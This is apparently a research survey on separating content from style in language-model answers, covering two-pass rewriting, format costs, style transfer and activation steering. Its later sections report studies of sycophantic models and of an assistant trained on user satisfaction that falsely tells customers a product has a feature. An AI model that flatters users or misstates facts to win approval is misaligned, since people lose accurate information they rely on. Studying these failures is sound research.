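| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Leave out the opening pleasantry | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedge every claim | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

The first two rows are the most informative, because neither instruction is a reason to leave out facts. When told to drop openers like "Certainly!" or "Great question!", Qwen cut its average answer from 448 words to 113. The hedging instruction changes content by design, since a hedged answer expresses less confidence. Plain language also requires some cuts, because the prompt ruled out all technical jargon. But Qwen's plain answers averaged 145 words instead of 436, and avoiding jargon would hardly require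 a cut that large.

### How much a rewrite recovers

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran the two-pass test on only ten questions and with only two restrictions, a ban on commas and a ban on "the". The three small models differed widely in how much length they recovered.

| Model | Length kept in one pass | Length kept in two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
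| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

In one example, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words. With "the" banned from the start, it wrote one paragraph of 55 words. When it instead rewrote the full answer to remove "the", it kept all seven numbered steps and used 323 words. The models could therefore write long answers under these restrictions, although Qwen still lost 60% of the length when it had to remove commas.

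These figures measure length rather than claims, and an answer can lose many claims without getting much shorter. Across the three models, answers written under the bullet-point ban kept 89% of the original length but only 58% of the claims. A rewrite probably keeps more claims than a new answer of the same length because the model has the original text to follow, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't test two-pass generation with the professional-tone or plain-language instructions, which matter more for writing to different readers. Simplifying the drug-trial summary for a patient requires decisions about content, unlike removing its commas.

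### Judging answers alone or side by side

Rating answers one at a time can hide this kind of loss, because a short answer can look adequate to a judge that hasn't seen what is missing. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers separately, the restricted answers scored 3.5% lower. When it compared both answers side by side, the difference was 23.4%. For the bullet-point ban, the difference was zero when the answers were rated separately and 12.9% when they were compared.

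The 3.5% and 23.4% figures measure somewhat different things. When the judge scored answers separately, it rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness. When it compared them side by side, it rated comprehensiveness and usefulness, with instructions to be discriminating and use the full scale. These differences could explain some of the gap, and a direct comparison may also exaggerate small contrasts. Checking answers against a list of required claims would avoid both problems, because an omitted bleeding risk would count as missing whether or not the judge saw another version.

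### Rewriting into a fixed format

Accuracy is easier to measure when questions have a single correct answer. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The models answered either freely or in one of four formats, such as JSON, a notation that programs can read easily. The "format tax" is the accuracy a model loses when it has to use one of these formats.

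Lee and colleagues first looked for the source of the loss. Many systems enforce a format with grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the rules. In the six open models, this raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 61.5% when the models answered freely, 57.3% when they were asked for a format, and 55.7% when the format was also enforced. Most of the loss therefore came from the request for a format.

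In the two-pass version, the first prompt didn't mention the format, and the second asked the model to convert its answer. Across 72 combinations of model, task and format, two passes were significantly more accurate than a single pass in 42 combinations and significantly less accurate in 2. The average gain was 6.8 percentage points. Hidden reasoning, where the model works in a private scratchpad before it writes a formatted answer, had a larger average gain of 9.2 points but reduced accuracy more often, improving 43 combinations and worsening 11. All 11 losses were on science and logic questions.

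Neither remedy worked as well for open-ended writing. A model judge rated texts by five models on a scale of 0 to 100. Writing directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, lowered scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points, while writing freely and then converting lowered them by 0.5 to 7.0. The scores changed little when the researchers stripped out the markup, so the prose itself had become worse. The second pass should only have added markup, but it evidently sometimes changed the sentences too.

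Newer closed models had little lost accuracy for a rewriting step to recover. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were on average 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate with a requested format than without one, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But a newer model can still fail when a grammar forces it into an unfamiliar format. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics with an enforced XML grammar, because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of solving the problem.

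### Did the second pass keep the answer or solve the problem again?

If the second call changes only the format, the two-pass score should equal the free-form score. The table shows the change from the free-form score, in percentage points, for the six open models without hidden reasoning.

| Model | Science, one pass | Science, two passes | Maths, one pass | Maths, two passes | Logic, one pass | Logic, two passes |
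|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

The two-pass score is higher than the free-form score in 15 of the 18 cases. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but the differences of 7 or 8 points on the science questions look real. The second call received the original question as well as the first answer, so it could solve the problem again. It may also have finished incomplete answers. For example, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-form answers to the logic puzzles were guesses with no reasoning. Some gains could instead come from scoring, if the first answer was correct but the scoring program couldn't find it.

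*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) separates some of these possibilities by giving a second model either a first model's draft, an empty placeholder in the same prompt, or only the question. On multiple-choice questions, most of the informative cases came from the second model solving the problem again, not from the content of the draft. The second model was asked to improve the answer, so a model asked only to reformat it might interfere less.

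Average accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and a second pass raises this to 47. The second pass may have corrected 7 wrong answers and left the rest alone, or corrected 15 and spoiled 8. In Lee and colleagues' one-pass tests without grammar enforcement, 24.1% of the answers that were correct in free form became wrong when the model had to use a format. Given the average scores, this implies that about 15 questions in 100 went from right to wrong and about 11 from wrong to right. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, but the net loss of 4 points understates how many answers changed.

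The second pass can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Qwen3 8B converted its logic answers to LaTeX using a formal description of the format and no examples, its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 26.8%. With only examples, it rose to 67.6% instead. The instructions for the second call can therefore matter as much as whether to make one.

If a chatbot only has to be right, it is useful for the rewriting call to attempt the problem again. But when several readers are supposed to get the same facts, that call might correct an error for only one of them. Withholding the question from the rewriting call would make this less likely, though the model could still change the facts based on its own knowledge.

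A system can also compare each rewrite with the first answer. In *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of how writing style affects essay scores, a model checks whether each rewritten essay keeps the original's meaning, arguments and facts. If it finds a change, the rewriting model gets its failed attempt back with an instruction to preserve the meaning strictly. The system rarely needed this second attempt, which is encouraging, but a single verdict on a whole essay could easily miss one changed condition.

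A rewrite may not achieve the requested style. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters described each of 100 images once, then rewrote the description in eight styles without seeing the image again. Compared with describing the image directly in each style, rewriting made no clear difference to how often the text met all three language targets (20.1% against 18.3%). Compliance with the required format fell from 89.5% to 63.5%, and with the length limit from 67.1% to 54.0%.

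### Is the format really the cause?

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, objects that a format does little harm in itself. Fan argues that producing valid JSON competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so it hurts only when the problem already uses most of that capacity. The test used 100 hard competition problems and compared a brief prompt, a long prose prompt that asked for a detailed analysis, and a JSON template that asked for the same analysis. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

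| Model | Brief prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The prose prompt is a useful control because a long template also requires more work. It accounts for 8 of the 36 points Haiku lost, which leaves 28 for the JSON. Much of that loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped, so its loss needs another explanation.

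Fan's account fits some of Lee and colleagues' results well. They found no loss for Haiku 4.5, but their formats had only two fields, for the reasoning and the answer. Haiku also did well in Fan's test with a similarly simple JSON template, scoring 90.3%. The researchers disagree more about how demanding a typical format is than about Haiku.

Limited capacity is a weaker explanation for the loss of content in ordinary answers. Leaving out "Certainly!" takes almost no effort, yet it made Qwen's answers 40% less comprehensive. Llama 3.3 70B lost more under the word and punctuation bans than Llama 3.1 8B did (34.7% against 25.9%), although a larger model should have more capacity to spare. The effects were small and inconsistent in versions of three models without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that this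 training ties thorough answers to a few familiar templates, and that a model gives a short answer when it can't use them. That seems the better explanation for their results, though capacity may still explain errors on hard problems.

Spare capacity is also difficult to measure. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate with the brief prompt, so accuracy doesn't show which has more to spare. Fan points out that on problems both solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665, a measure that at least doesn't depend on the format results. But the evidence that Sonnet is immune is weak. When Fan later repeated a test of the detailed JSON template, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the provider runs the model, because Sonnet's scores in other conditions stayed stable.

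Even a strong model may lose accuracy when it has to answer in a set format. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems with a brief prompt and 91.0% in JSON, though the difference is only seven problems and could be chance.

The remedy is much the same whichever explanation is right. Fan had models reason freely and then produce the JSON within a single response. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it reasoned and wrote JSON at the same time and 89.0% with no format. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% when it did both at once and 59.6% with no format. With two separate rounds, Haiku reached 86% and GPT-4o-mini 59%, so a second call may help slightly more than a clear break within one response. GPT-4o did better with the delayed format (58.3%) than with no format (53.0%), perhaps because the two-phase instructions helped it organise its reasoning.

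### Separating content and form word by word

Some designs keep the two concerns apart while the model writes, so they need no second draft. Deco-G, the system by Deng and colleagues that leaves the format to a separate module, multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next token by the module's estimate that the finished text will meet the format:

new probability ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(format will be met | text so far, token)^γ

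The exponent γ controls how strongly the format affects the choice, and its default value is 1. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and gives "total" a probability of 0.6 and "final" a probability of 0.3. The required phrase is "The final answer is", and the module estimates a 0.2 chance of meeting the format after "total" and 0.9 after "final". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.12 for "total" and 0.27 for "final", so "final" becomes the more likely choice. During the reasoning, most tokens leave the required phrase equally possible later, so the module has little effect on which token is chosen.

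On school mathematics, Deco-G scored 85.2% with Llama 3.1 8B, 88.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 91.7% with Qwen3 8B. Simply asking for the required phrase in the prompt gave 82.3%, 83.6% and 90.5%. These gains of 1 to 5 points are the fairest comparison, because Deco-G's lead of up to 33 points over JSON prompts also reflects a difference in format. The method works for forms that a program can specify exactly, such as a required phrase or a maximum length, but qualities such as "reassuring" or "suitable for a patient" are hard to specify this way.

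Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, address wording more directly. Models that answer from a source often copy it stiffly, while random sampling makes the wording livelier but less faithful. Their method, Collaborative Decoding, calculates two sets of scores for the next token, one with the source in view and one without it, and mixes them:

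mixed score = α × (score with source) + (1 − α) × (score without source)

The weight α changes at every decoding step. It rises when the two predictions disagree or when the model is unsure without the source, so the source has more influence where facts matter. The method also favours candidate tokens closely related to the source. In one example, the model's memory gave 14 as the number of seasons Michael Jordan played, but the source gave 15, and this preference led the method to select the correct number.

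In conversations based on supplied facts, a model judge rated 90.8% of Llama 2 7B's replies faithful with this method, compared with 86.9% when the model always chose its most likely next token and 75.3% with a common form of random sampling. The method's replies were also nearly as varied as the sampled ones. But without the second step, only 85.5% were faithful. Evidently, a model that helps with the wording but can't see the source adds some claims of its own, which the second step has to remove. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the method raised the share of faithful replies only from 91.9% to 92.6%, so larger models may have little to gain.

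Like Deco-G, Collaborative Decoding leaves no committed content to check. Both also need access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

### What the separation costs

According to Lee and colleagues, two-pass generation needs an extra call, takes longer and uses about twice as many tokens. A chatbot also can't start showing the final text until the first answer is complete. If the model reasons and formats within one response, it avoids the extra call but still writes out both parts. Hidden reasoning also needs only one call and adds a variable number of tokens.

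Deco-G took 1.67 times as long per token as ordinary generation on the school mathematics problems. It also needs a format module fitted to each language model, and Deng and colleagues trained this module on more than a million sample responses. Collaborative Decoding needs no training, but it computes two predictions for every token.

Using two passes adds the most calls per reader when there is only one reader, who needs two calls instead of one. If every reader's version starts from the same first answer, ten versions take eleven calls instead of ten. Checking each version against that answer would add another ten.

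## Can style be changed without touching content?

The second call in two-pass generation performs style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while trying to keep its content. Researchers built systems for this task well before chatbots could do it. The systems differ mainly in how they decide what counts as style, and a wrong decision changes the content.

### Four ways to restyle a text

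Early neural systems turned a sentence into a list of numbers and reserved some of the numbers for style. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, trained a network to represent a sentence by a general code for its content plus separate settings for properties such as sentiment and tense. To restyle a sentence, such a system keeps the code, changes the style setting and turns the result back into words.

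Decoding can introduce its own errors. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* includes an experiment that made informal comments more formal by shifting their embeddings and decoding the results. One comment, "But if you think they are youre prob right", became "If you think that they are, however, you are likely to be right", which keeps even the hedge. Another, "umm no stop asking dumb questions!", became "Humpty, no. Stop asking stupid questions.", which replaces "umm" with a name.

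Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) edited the words directly in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*. Their system compares how often a phrase appears in texts of each style:

score = (count in the original style + 1) / (count in the target style + 1)

If "horrible" appears 89 times in negative reviews and 5 times in positive ones, its score is 90/6 = 15. The system treats phrases with high scores as style markers and deletes them. It then finds a similar sentence in the target style and uses that sentence's markers to fill the gaps. This would be risky for the drug trial because "excluded" is probably much more common in medical journals than in patient leaflets. The system might delete it as a marker of medical style, and the kidney exclusion would be lost.

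Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) used a neutral intermediate text in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*. One model paraphrases a sentence, which removes much of its style, and a second model adds the new style. To add Shakespeare's style, for example, the second model is trained to turn paraphrases of Shakespeare back into the originals. This is a commit-then-render design, with the paraphrase as the committed content. Its built-in weakness is that the second model may learn to add details as well as style, because the original sentences in its training data can contain details that the paraphrases lost.

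The simplest method today is to prompt a large model. Prompting needs no training texts and works with almost any description of a style, but it does not strictly limit what the model changes. The results are often good. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o rewrite training conversations in new tones, and 95 of 100 rewrites checked manually preserved the content.

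### Is sentiment a style?

Review websites have huge numbers of texts with star ratings, so many researchers tested style transfer by turning negative reviews into positive ones. But changing "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" to "The soup was hot and the waiter was kind" reverses both claims and keeps only the topic and sentence structure. The same operation could change "serious bleeding doubled" in the drug trial to "serious bleeding halved".

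*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* notes that studies usually treat sentiment as style, but that treating it as content is also reasonable. If content means the claims a text makes, sentiment is often part of the content. Success at changing sentiment is therefore not evidence that a system can change register while keeping the claims the same.

Other supposed styles are also partly content. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) adjusts formality and conceptual complexity without needing matching texts in two styles. A writer can often make a sentence more formal without changing its claims, but making a text conceptually simpler usually means leaving out some claims or adding explanations.

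### How composite scores can mislead

Researchers usually score style transfer on how strongly the output shows the new style, how much of the content it keeps and how fluent it is. Many then multiply the three scores. This stops a system from doing well by copying its input, because a copy that keeps all the content but scores zero for style gets zero overall.

Multiplying a system's average style and content scores can still give it credit when every output fails. Suppose a system copies one sentence unchanged and replaces another with an unrelated sentence that matches the target style perfectly. Its average scores for style and content are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. Krishna and colleagues recommended combining the scores for each sentence before averaging, which gives 0 in this case.

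Many studies use embedding similarity to measure how well a rewrite preserves content, but this score can stay high even when the rewrite reverses a claim.

### Why unlabelled text can't settle the split

A system that learns separate codes for content and style has to find the boundary between them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no amount of unlabelled data is enough on its own to determine that boundary.

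A small example shows why. Suppose that two independent numbers determine each text, c for content and s for style, and that both follow the same standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures of them:

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as the content c and the style s, and anyone who knows u and v can calculate c and s exactly. A network that learned u and v would reconstruct every text perfectly and fit the data just as well as one that learned c and s. But if its designer mistook v for the style and changed it, the content would change too. Locatello and colleagues showed that any set of independent factors has infinitely many mixed versions like this. To choose between them, a system needs labels, matched examples or an assumption about how texts arise.

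Style labels help, but they don't solve the problem if content and style are correlated in the training texts. Patient leaflets, for example, probably contain fewer figures than journal articles. A system trained with labels that show only which texts are leaflets could learn to leave out figures as part of the style.

Matched examples can settle the question in principle. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* proves this for the content and style vectors that its network learns. Training penalises three kinds of error:

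- the two vectors together fail to reconstruct the original embedding;
- two texts with the same content and different styles get different content vectors;
- two texts with the same style and different content get different style vectors.

If all three errors are zero, the content vector depends only on the content and the style vector only on the style. Any two solutions then differ only in how they encode the same information. The third penalty rules out the mixture above, because v changes whenever c changes, even if s stays the same. The proof assumes that every text has exactly one content and one style, and that the two are independent.

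Training with style labels or matched texts does not always remove content from a style embedding. The same paper tested two published style-embedding models on short reviews that were equally likely to be about food or drink. A classifier given only the style embedding identified the topic with 96% accuracy for one model and 97% for the other.

### What a network learned from headlines

The proof also leaves open where the matched examples come from. In August 2026, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* reported an attempt to learn content and style from 20,000 news headlines. For each headline, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one partner with the same content in a different style and another with the same style but different content. For the second partner, the model was prompted to keep the "grammatical skeleton" and write about a university. "Queen Camilla is a mom of 2: What to know about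 her children" became "Professor Thompson is a mentor of 10: What to know about her students".

The network reconstructed the headlines well, but it didn't separate content from style well. Its style vector mostly captured the grammatical skeleton. When it combined the content of one headline with the style of another, the results were often nonsense:

| Headline | Headline that supplied the style | Result |
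|---|---|---|
| Court rules NY Democrats gerrymandered district boundaries | 'Teflon' Mark Rutte is longest-serving Dutch prime minister | 'Nodes' NYC courting's become last of state district judges |
| West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce | Vietnam to lift Covid-19 restrictions on international flights | Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians |

The evidence is a few examples, with no score for the whole set. Still, the cause seems clear. The network learned the definition of style implied by the examples it learned from. Headlines with the same skeleton often share a style, but headlines with different skeletons can too.

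The same method worked better on simple restaurant reviews written by a model. It usually kept the restaurant and the dish, but not always the opinion. With a favourable review as the style example, "Panda's Palace has an awful Pad Thai that tastes terrible" became "Panda's Palace serves incredible Pad Thai that tastes amazing". The researchers also rewrote each of ten reviews in the style of 100 others and measured the average sentiment of the results on a scale from −2 to +2. The rewrites of a complaint about extremely over-salted chicken averaged +0.53.

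### Steering style and truth separately

Activation steering changes style by altering the model's activations as it writes, so it can also disturb the content. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *StyliTruth* by giving style and truth separate directions.

Shen and colleagues looked for the attention heads that matter for style. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has many attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier words and output a vector. The researchers ran about 4,000 pairs of answers through the model, each with one answer in the target style and one in ordinary language. For every head, they trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two kinds of answer apart, then selected the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. They found the heads that matter for truth in the same way, using 2,312 pairs of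 true and false answers.

The difference between an attention head's outputs for stylised and ordinary answers gives a style direction, and the difference between its outputs for true and false answers gives a truth direction. Directions from different heads were almost at right angles, so they hardly interfered with each other. But in heads that were sensitive to both properties, the style and truth directions overlapped significantly more than in other heads.

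Suppose the output of such a head had only two numbers, with the style direction s = (1, 0) and the truth direction t = (−0.6, 0.8). Moving the output 2 units along s adds (2, 0). To see how far this moves the output along t, multiply the matching numbers and add them up:

2 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −1.2

The push towards the style is therefore also a push away from the truth. Adding 1.2 units along t would cancel this, but it would also weaken the style:

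(2, 0) + 1.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, 0.96)

The truth reading is back to 0, while the style has fallen from 2 to 1.28. StyliTruth avoids this by first removing the part of t that lies along s:

t − (t · s)s = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

Rescaled to length 1, the new truth direction is (0, 1), at a right angle to s. Moving 1.5 units along it gives a total shift of (2, 1.5). The truth reading is now 2 × (−0.6) + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0, and the style is still 2. The style push still lowers the truth reading by 1.2, but the system can now cancel that drop without reducing the style. The best version of StyliTruth used 64 directions for each property and adjusted the size of the push for every token.

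Removing part of the truth direction discards information. Shen and colleagues estimate the loss at K/d, where K is the number of style directions and d is the length of a head's output, and they call it negligible. But a head in their main model, Qwen 1.5 14B, outputs 128 numbers, so with K = 64 the loss by their formula is about half. They also assume in this estimate that the style and truth directions have no special overlap, but they found such overlap in these heads.

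### How much truth the style costs

Shen and colleagues tested two styles, Shakespeare's English and the Chinese of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century novel. The questions came from TruthfulQA, translated for the Chinese tests. A classifier judged the style, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and informative. The table compares StyliTruth with three of the five other steering methods they tested.

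| Method | Red Chamber: in style | Red Chamber: true and informative | Shakespeare: in style | Shakespeare: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Steer | 8% | 60% | 39% | 24% |
| ITI | 98% | 10% | 99% | 19% |
| DRESS | 99% | 31% | 98% | 33% |
| StyliTruth | 91% | 50% | 98% | 39% |

LM Steer's truthfulness in Chinese means little because it hardly changed the style. Among the methods that produced the style, StyliTruth kept the most true and informative answers in both languages. However, it had an advantage over pure style methods like DRESS because it learned its truth directions from the collection that also supplied the test questions.

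Even the best method, StyliTruth, made the model's answers clearly worse. With StyliTruth, 50% of answers were true and informative, compared with 68% with no steering directions, though the unsteered model produced almost no Red Chamber style.

These percentages come from a small test. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions, but Shen and colleagues don't state how many they used for the final test, either in their paper or in their earlier preprint, *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025). Every truthfulness score in the main results is a multiple of 1/72, so they probably used 72. If so, StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in Shakespearean English is only four questions (28 against 24), which could easily be chance. The lead in Chinese (36 against 22) and the loss from steering (49 against 36) are probably real.

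The scores have other problems. Under the Chinese instructions, GPT-4o judged whether an answer was correct to some degree, while under the English ones it judged whether the answer was correct, so the Chinese test was more lenient. One of the other methods also has the same eight Red Chamber scores for two models, which looks like a copying error.

The composite score obscures much of the loss in truthfulness. It is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of answers that are true and informative, and a style score, which is the product of style strength, embedding similarity and fluency. Fluency is 1/(1 + log perplexity), where perplexity measures how hard the text is for the model to predict. A typical perplexity of 18 gives a fluency of only 0.26, so the style score would be 0.26 even with perfect style strength and similarity. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two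 parts, so if StyliTruth had lost no truthfulness in Chinese, its composite score would have risen only from 0.237 to about 0.252.

Bad text can also get a high style score. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a method called Vector Prompt scored 0.32 for Shakespearean style, compared with 0.22 for StyliTruth, but only 3 of Vector Prompt's 72 answers were both true and informative. Its fluency score implies a perplexity of about 2, which suggests very repetitive text.

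The sample answers show that changing the style can also change the content. StyliTruth's Red Chamber-style answer to a question about what the Emancipation Proclamation did was that it freed everyone from page boys to worn-out old servants. The proclamation applied only to enslaved people in areas in rebellion against the United States, so the answer omits this condition and adds servants who belong in the novel. ITI's answer in the same style to whether Apple computers can get viruses was, in effect, "Why bother about that!", which doesn't answer the question.

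Some of the examples are less clear than Shen and colleagues suggest. They say the style caused DRESS to give a false answer when asked whether birds can add as well as humans. The full reply starts with garbled words but ends by denying that birds match human precision. StyliTruth's own samples include the false claim that medieval scholars generally thought the Earth was flat.

### Style first, truth second

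Shen and colleagues also tried steering in two passes, first pushing the model towards Red Chamber style and then pushing the result towards the truth.

| Method | Style score | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Style pass only | 0.123 | 33% |
| Style pass, then truth pass | 0.016 | 35% |
| Both at once, without separating the directions | 0.110 | 32% |
| StyliTruth | 0.155 | 50% |

The truth pass removed most of the style but hardly improved the answers. They were now almost as plain as the model's unsteered answers but still scored far below the 68% it achieved without steering, probably because the first pass had already put false claims into the text and the second pass mostly kept them.

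This is weak evidence against separation in general, because Shen and colleagues did not test the opposite order, which a commit-then-render design uses. Their results do suggest that correcting a text after styling it is a poor substitute.

### Warmth apart from sycophancy

A warm assistant should be able to disagree with the user, but fine-tuning models for warmth can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to steer warmth and sycophancy separately in the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. Their method gives each trait its own coordinate and sets it to a chosen level, whereas ordinary steering shifts it by a fixed amount. They measured how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer when given two options.

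| Steering | Sycophantic choices | Warm choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, separate coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering towards warmth didn't increase sycophancy, though sycophancy was already at 85%, so it had little room to rise. Steering away from sycophancy also cut warm choices by more than half. Separating the coordinates recovered only some of the lost warmth.

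The mathematics guarantees that changing one coordinate leaves the other alone, but the model's behaviour did not follow the coordinates exactly. Even after the separation, the average activations for sycophantic and cold answers stayed close together. Ogasawara and colleagues conclude that the two traits overlap in ways that a pair of straight directions can't capture. They also found few training examples in their target region, where answers are warm but not sycophantic.

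Results were similar for other pairs of traits. Across ten combinations of closely related traits, such as seeking power and cooperating with other AI systems, the new method reduced one trait's influence on the other by about 45%. On the newer Qwen3 8B, it gave more control than the ordinary method in one setting and less in another.

The example texts for warmth separated tone from content better than the steering did. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote answers to 1,000 prompts at five levels, from very cold to very warm. The instructions required them to keep the same facts, recommendation, degree of certainty and degree of agreement with the user at every level. GPT-6 Astra then checked the answers against a specification of the required content, without knowing the intended warmth. In 503 cases the specification required contradicting the user's belief, and no answer at any level endorsed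 it.

The five versions also preserved 5,828 of the 6,100 required facts that Astra checked, or 95.5%. Another 260 were missing or incomplete, and 12 were contradicted. No person reviewed every answer, and Astra may have been lenient towards text by a related model. Because small losses add up across versions, all five answers met the full specification for only 73.8% of the prompts. The results depended heavily on how the researchers organised the writing. Between 74% and 80% of the answers met the specification in the first three rounds, compared with 96% in the last, when the model wrote in batches of only 20 prompts.

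## Can one model find the answer and another explain it?

Two-pass prompting does not change the model, so habits learned in training, such as telling readers what they like to hear, can return in the second call. Developers usually train chatbots partly by rewarding the kinds of answer that people or other models prefer. The reward applies to the whole text, so better claims, better wording, or claims that are less accurate but more welcome can all increase it.

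### What preference judges reward

Models do much of the comparing. A reward model scores an answer to predict how much people would like it, while a model judge picks the better of two answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The score below is the share of pairs where the judge preferred markdown minus the share where it preferred prose.

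| Judge | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73–97%. The human sample is small and the judges are old models by late 2026, but the gap between the people and those four judges is large.

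A preference for bullet points does little harm if the claims stay the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also tested features that can affect the claims. They had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the preferences of four reward models and three model judges with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons, while choosing at random would give about 50%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

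Vagueness matters most here because it changes the content. In one example, the specific answer says exercise reduces visceral fat and lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says it "helps with weight" and "supports health". A model rewarded for the vague version would learn to make weaker claims. In the drug trial, it might describe the doubling of serious bleeding as "some effects on bleeding".

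Some of these preferences probably come from people. In the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these mild preferences. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained them on examples that marked the exaggerated version as worse, disagreement with people fell only to 32.5%. Using human judges doesn't fully solve the problem, because fake references and rich formatting sway them too, according to earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

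### When approval changes the claims

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training a model on user satisfaction. In their test, a shopping assistant had private information about three products, while the customer wanted a particular feature and could see only the prices. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

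| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had made its beliefs less accurate. Separating content from wording might help with this kind of failure, because the right information was available but no longer determined what the assistant told the customer.

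The effect can be much smaller. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, on messages preferred by simulated audiences of 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a relative increase of 188.6% and the paper's most striking figure. With the same training method, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Most of the other measures of harmful content rose slightly.

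The audience's approval may not have caused all of this. In one version of the sales task, Qwen's trained pitches beat the untrained ones only 50.08% of the time, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Training on messages chosen at random would show how much of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself.

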